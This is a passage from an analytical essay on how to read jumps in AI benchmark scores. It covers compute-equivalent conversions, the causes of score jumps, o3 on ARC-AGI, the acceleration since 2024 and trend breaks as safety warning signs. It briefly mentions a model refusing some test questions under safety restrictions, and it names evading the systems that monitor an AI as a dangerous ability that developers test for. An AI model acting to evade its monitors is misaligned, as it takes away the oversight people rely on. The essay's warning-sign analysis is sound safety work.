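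The last main argument is that AI could speed up its own development. AI Impacts saw no strong reason to expect this feedback loop to be unusually fast, but it wrote years before the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic in 2026. It found none of the arguments convincing and called the question open.

The Transformer partly supports the view that progress comes in large steps. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, it accounts for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale, and they describe progress as "more punctuated than smooth". But researchers had introduced attention, its central mechanism, three years earlier for machine translation, and the best models' loss did not drop suddenly when the Transformer appeared. Its advantage grew as companies spent more on computation, so one large step in design produced years of fairly steady improvement.

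### Whether a new paradigm would be different

Byrnes's 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a very sharp rise once a new kind of AI replaces language models. His 2026 review adds that if better learning algorithms have gained less than tenfold since the Transformer, researchers apparently get close to the limits of an approach quite quickly, and could do the same with a new one.

Byrnes also expects the new approach to need very little computation and no large collection of training text. Researchers could then repeat experiments much faster than they can with language models. Byrnes doesn't consider the history of language models strong evidence for any of this, and nobody can measure how much computation an undiscovered algorithm needs.

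Critics reply that the first version of a new technology is usually poor. Early cars were only slightly better than horses, and early refrigerators could contaminate the ice with ammonia. Models that reason before answering also started this way, and OpenAI had a prototype by late 2023, long before it released o1. Companies also try new ideas in small models first, so a breakthrough may go through several weak versions before anyone uses it in a large model.

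The reply is less reassuring if the missing piece can be added to existing models. Even a crude version would then start with a language model's speed and knowledge of nearly every subject. One critic who expects gradual progress still gave around a 10% chance that a breakthrough would take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level within about a month.

### How large a gain would count as a jump

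The paper that introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to convert a gain into years. On its original scale, where GPT-5 is about one point above GPT-4, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that the best models improved by 0.55 points a year. They also estimated that multiplying training computation by g adds 0.168 × ln g points. A compute-equivalent gain of g should do the same, so it is worth

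0.168 × ln g / 0.55 ≈ 0.31 × ln g years

| Compute-equivalent gain | Ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 weeks |
| 2 | 2.5 months |
| 10 | 8 months |
| 26 | 1 year |
| 50 | 14 months |
| 13 million | 5 years |
| 170 trillion | 10 years |

A twofold gain would hardly be noticeable, since it adds 0.12 points and the ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 points of one another. A tenfold gain adds 0.39 points and would put a company clearly ahead. It is reasonable to call a change in design a jump in ability only if it produces at least a full year of progress in a single model, which takes about a 26-fold gain. That is larger than the gains Amodei calls "very large" and about the size of the Transformer's gain in the translation test.

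No known change in language models comes close to AI Impacts' threshold of ten years' progress at once. Even a 22,000-fold gain, an earlier estimate of all algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023, would equal only about three years' progress if it arrived in a single step.

The conversion is rough. The value of 0.168 is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, and the separate values give one-year gains from 16 to 98. Progress also sped up after April 2024, to 0.69 points a year, which raises the central figure from 26 to about 60. The five- and ten-year rows depend on the formula holding far beyond the data.

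A new approach could still produce a jump of several years without being millions of times more efficient, if its first version used little computation. Suppose it matched the best models with a thousandth of their computation. Scaling it up a thousandfold would add about two years of ordinary progress by the same formula. If each increase in computation also helped twice as much as it does now, the jump would be about four years. Companies that already owned the chips might be able to scale it up quickly.

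## How to tell what a jump in scores means

A developer can train a model with and without a design change and compare the scores. Outsiders usually see only the finished model and its scores, so when a score jumps, they have to infer the cause. That cause affects what they should expect from the next model.

### Six causes and how to check for them

| Cause of the jump | Observation that points to it | What to expect next |
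|---|---|---|
| A steep benchmark | Scores on shallower benchmarks rise no faster than usual | Little further rise on this benchmark, ordinary gains elsewhere |
| Training aimed at the test | The lead shrinks on new questions or on other tests of the same skill | A low score on the next version of the test |
| More computation per answer | The lead shrinks when every model gets the same budget | Similar scores at a lower price, and higher ones only for those who pay more |
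| A changed mix of benchmarks | The jump disappears when old and new models take one fixed set of tests | A rate of progress that depends on which benchmarks join the mix |
| A long gap between releases | The rise per month is ordinary | A small step, if the next model comes soon |
| A real gain in ability | The lead survives the other checks and shows up in work outside the tests | A higher starting point, and possibly faster progress |

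A jump in scores can have several causes at once. In June 2026, the company Mercor recorded the largest jump so far between leading models on its software engineering benchmark. According to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, scored 45.3%. But on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Fable 5 was less than 5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and less than 1 point ahead of the previous record.

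One can check whether steepness is enough to explain this. Going from 45.3% to 65.5% multiplies the odds of success by about 2.3. For a gap of 4.75 ECI points to do that, the benchmark needs a slope of

ln 2.3 / 4.75 ≈ 0.17

which lies between WeirdML's 0.08 and ARC-AGI's 0.21. A fairly steep benchmark could therefore turn a modest lead into 20 percentage points. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on the ECI, scored only 40.8%. Each score also has a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance or a particular strength in software may explain part of Fable 5's lead.

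A long gap between releases is the easiest cause to check. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had an ECI of 133 in April 2025, and the company's next model in Epoch AI's table, Muse Spark, had 152.6 a year later. The best models gained about 14 points in a typical year, so only 5 or 6 points of Meta's almost 20-point rise need another explanation. Meta may have been catching up with the best models.

A changed mix can have just as large an effect. In September 2026, many comparisons gave Claude Fable 5.1 a lead of 66 to 61 over GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that these figures came from an outdated version of the index. Both models scored 53 on the current version.

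Even the rules for running a test can change a score. Fable 5 refused some questions because of its safety restrictions, and evaluators had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure or let the older Opus 4.8 answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of tasks in tests by the company Artificial Analysis. If a model refuses 8% of tasks and solves 80% of the rest, it scores about 74% when refusals count as failures. Removing the restrictions would then add about 6 points without making the model more capable.

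A real gain can be a one-time step or the start of a faster trend, and the first scores after a jump can't show which. Suppose models had been gaining 6 points a year, and a new method adds 7 points at once. If the old rate then resumes, after two years they will be 19 points above their level before the jump. If the method also raises the rate to 14 points a year, they will be 35 points above that level.

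### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the coloured-square puzzles. The best GPT models had taken four years to raise their scores on it from 0% to 5%. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7% and 87.5% on 100 puzzles that were not public, and calls the result a "step-function increase" in AI capabilities.

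The two scores came from the same model with different amounts of computation. It made 6 attempts at each puzzle for the lower score, at about $26 per puzzle, and 1,024 attempts for the higher one, at about $4,560 per puzzle. The second run cost about $453,000 more in total, and the model solved about 12 more puzzles, which works out to roughly $38,000 for each extra solution. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

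OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped. A high score on these puzzles also didn't require a general ability. Years earlier, simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules could reach up to 50%, and a combination of entries to ARC Prize's own contest that used little computing power had reached 81% on another private set.

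ARC Prize still had good reason to think something important had changed. Giving GPT-4 more computation would not have produced these scores, because models of that kind mostly reapplied patterns from their training. ARC Prize thought o3 could combine such patterns into a new procedure for an unfamiliar puzzle by searching through possible chains of reasoning. OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, so this explanation was partly speculation.

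The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 provides a partial check. It was a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and had not trained directly on the puzzles, and it could not use as much computation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports these results:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | |
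| Released o3, medium reasoning | 53% | 2.9% |
| Released o3, low reasoning | 41% | 1.9% |

The released model scored 53%, more than 20 points below the preview's cheaper run. Too many things had changed at once to say how much of the drop was due to computation, training on the puzzles or other differences. But the released model still scored far above GPT-4o's 5%, so heavy spending and direct practice can't explain the whole jump.

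Much of the remaining jump is consistent with a steep benchmark. GPT-4o scored 128.8 on the ECI, and the released o3 scored 147.1. With Epoch AI's slope and difficulty for ARC-AGI, the formula predicts scores of 3% and 59%. This is a weak test, because Epoch AI estimates the curve partly from such results. The gain of 18 ECI points was still large. It took eleven months, but would have taken three years at the rate of models without reasoning, which gained about 6 points a year.

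On the same curve, the preview's two scores correspond to ECIs of about 151 and 155, levels that released models first passed in November and December 2025. The preview was therefore a fairly good indication of what the next year would bring, and people who dismissed it because of its cost would have missed that. But anyone who expected o3 to bring that level of ability to users in early 2025 would have been about a year too early.

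ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder puzzles, came out in March 2025. ARC Prize had predicted that o3 might score below 30% on it even with a lot of computation, and that a smart person would score above 95%. The released o3 scored below 3%. Its earlier success could have come from practice on the old puzzles, or the new ones could have been too hard for it, and we can't tell which from the low score alone.

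By autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had solved 93.8% of ARC-AGI-2, so earlier low scores on that test had been a poor guide to how long it would stay difficult. ARC Prize has also added ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently an AI agent learns in unfamiliar interactive environments. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was easily the best model on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026.

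### The faster rise since 2024

A jump on one benchmark may be caused by something particular to that benchmark, so a change in several broad measures at about the same time is stronger evidence of a real jump in ability. Epoch AI found that the best models' ECI scores rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR's time horizons also began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI later found that scores rose by 14 points a year for the best reasoning models since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering.

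Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that shoots up towards infinity, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. For the first three measures, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

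The researchers also checked whether more frequent releases had made progress look faster. They filled in scores for the days between record-setting models along a straight line, so that ten small releases counted the same as one large one, and still found the acceleration. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and companies have not been training them for those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might be hard to detect.

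Critics argue that changes in the tests, which happened alongside changes in the models, may instead explain the whole pattern. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Epoch AI's method estimates slopes for these benchmarks that are about 1.5 times as steep as those for older ones.

Changing the tests in an index can make it rise faster even when models improve at a steady rate. Suppose that models gain 2 points in knowledge and 10 in reasoning every year. An index that gives knowledge three quarters of the weight and reasoning one quarter rises by 4 points a year (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10). If new benchmarks reverse the weights, the index rises by 8 points a year.

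The critics' explanation can also account for the other measures. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so it should show no acceleration. The mathematics index joins one older, shallower benchmark to several newer, steeper ones. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single actions, while most of the longer ones need many correct steps in a row, so success on them responds more sharply to a small gain in ability. The share of tasks solved began to rise faster just as models finished the short ones. On this view, the ECI and the time horizons don't confirm each other, because both switched to steeper tests at about the same time.

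The ECI is supposed to correct for steepness, which weakens this explanation. That correction assumes a shared curve, which is doubtful. Even so, the critics have shown that a change of tests could produce the bend, but not that it did.

Comparing models released within a month of each other avoids much of the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 less than four weeks later, after training the same underlying model to reason. The ECI score rose from 133.1 to 139.7, when ordinary progress would have added about one point in that time. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index. Training models to reason therefore produced a real gain on these tests, though a mix of tests that rewards reasoning could exaggerate its size.

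The evidence for acceleration is strongest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, which also makes it easier to train models in these fields with reinforcement learning. It is much less clear that progress has sped up on work that is hard to grade. If new benchmarks continue to resemble recent ones, a rate of 14 points a year may predict the next model's ECI quite well but poorly predict how much better the model will be at tasks such as managing a project.

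### The record of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI gave it an ECI of 174, compared with 169 for the previous record-holder, GPT-6 Astra, and noted that it beat the earlier trend. At 14 points a year, the difference is worth

5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

of ordinary progress. GPT-6 Astra had come out on 3 September, a little over two months earlier, so about half of the step was what the trend would have added anyway.

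The result looks larger against the trend line than against the last record. A straight line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's table, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, reaches about 168 on the day of Fable 5.2's release. Fable 5.2 was therefore 6 points, or about five months, ahead of the line. AI Impacts found that sudden advances worth more than ten years of progress were rare, and this step would not meet even a one-year threshold.

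Part of those five months may come from changes in the scale. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results can shift the score of a model that has not changed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, close to the trend line, but by November its score was 169. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar upward shift, its lead over the old line falls to about 3 points. The mix of tests has also changed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that the index would include seven more benchmarks.

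The scores are also estimates. The 90% interval for Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3 points in either direction. If Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have similar margins and their errors are independent, the gap between them could be from half a point to 9.5 points, which is equivalent to between two weeks and eight months of progress at the trend rate.

Fable 5.2 also uses a great deal of computation. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O’Shei (2026) cites measurements by Artificial Analysis, whose index the model also led. Fable 5.2 produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. These figures don't show how much of its ECI lead it would keep on a smaller budget. Finding out would require running it and its rivals at the same cost per task.

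Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 was hardly better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and much better on others. It made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which Mowshowitz takes as proof that it can do work that AI previously couldn't. Opus 5.5 stayed ahead on two tests in which a judge assesses finished work. Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks and expects most users to notice little difference on other tasks.

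Results outside the benchmarks suggest that the gain is at least partly real. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before its release and wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A model can't do such things by memorising test answers. However, Anthropic chose these examples, and the announcement doesn't include a comparable list of failures.

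Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. This doesn't contradict the gain on the ECI, because a pass-or-fail standard can hide improvement below the pass mark. But it does show that a model can set a record on the ECI and still fall short at an ordinary office job.

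Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about the same. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one company's training explains the high score, although a change in the mix of benchmarks could have raised both scores.

### Trend breaks as warning signs

Anthropic's July 2026 policy treats faster progress as a warning sign if it reaches twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and AI's own contribution to research is a plausible cause. The second condition prevents some false alarms. From September 2024, the best reasoning models improved 2.3 times as fast as other models, so a rule based only on speed might have triggered a warning then, when AI was doing little of the research.

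The word "sustained" matters as much, because the estimated speed depends heavily on the starting point. The table below shows the rise to Fable 5.2's score of 174 from each of four earlier models.

| Starting model | ECI | Months before Fable 5.2 | Points per year since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 15 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 | 11 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 5 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 2 | 27 |

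Compared with the trend of 14 points a year, progress has been 1.4 times as fast since GPT-5 and 1.9 times as fast since Fable 5. The shorter period gives the higher figure, but figures for shorter periods depend more on errors in the two scores being compared and on any revision of the scale between them. Figures for longer periods are more reliable but take longer to show a change in pace.

AI would keep improving while researchers waited to be certain that progress had sped up. If the rate doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, which is about the margin of error for one model. After six months the gap would be 7 points and much harder to dismiss, but AI would already have made as much progress as it used to make in a year. Companies can detect a change somewhat earlier by testing models they have not released.

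Reporting can easily leave out the uncertainty. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That range runs from well short of Anthropic's threshold to well past it. Linford (2026) put only the doubling in the headline, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*.

### Waiting for a recognisable level

Some critics think that watching AI climb a scale gives false comfort. They argued in 2023 that many people plan as though AI had an IQ, even though hardly anyone would say it has one. These people expect AI to rise through recognisable levels until everyone agrees that it has become too capable, and they see little need to act before then. Some even oppose a pause in AI development because they think a frightening but limited accident, a "warning shot", would make governments more willing to cooperate.

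The critics doubt that such a moment will come. Experts could not agree even on how intelligent AI already was. Yann LeCun said that AI was nowhere near as intelligent as a cat or a dog, while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the field's highest prize with him, warned of catastrophe. People also get used to each advance. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to avoid being replaced by AI. The critics think AI safety researchers would have called this a major warning sign if someone had predicted it five years earlier, but it changed little when it happened.

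Later events support the critics on this point. In its report on o3, ARC Prize proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Google DeepMind researchers were still finding such tasks in 2026, but Linford reports that an AI research system proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 that same year. Anyone waiting for ARC Prize's criterion to be met before taking precautions would not yet have taken any.

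The obvious reply is that a poor indicator is better than none, and a rough calculation supports it. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that AI progress really does speed up dangerously. An alarm based on test scores goes off in 80% of the years when this happens and, because of steep benchmarks and other false causes, in 20% of the years when it doesn't. After an alarm, the chance of a real speed-up is

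(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

and if the alarm stays silent, the chance is about 3%. Most alarms would be false, so it would be unreasonable to halt all development every time. But a chance of 31% easily justifies a few weeks of repeating the tests with equal budgets, fixed sets of benchmarks and new questions.

Another advantage of a trend break over a recognisable level is that detecting one requires comparing AI's progress only with its own past, not with people. This is also its main limitation, because steady progress never produces a break. At a constant 14 points a year, AI would gain the equivalent of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 every 17 months, and it could acquire a dangerous ability along the way. A developer therefore also needs direct tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or evading the systems that monitor the AI.
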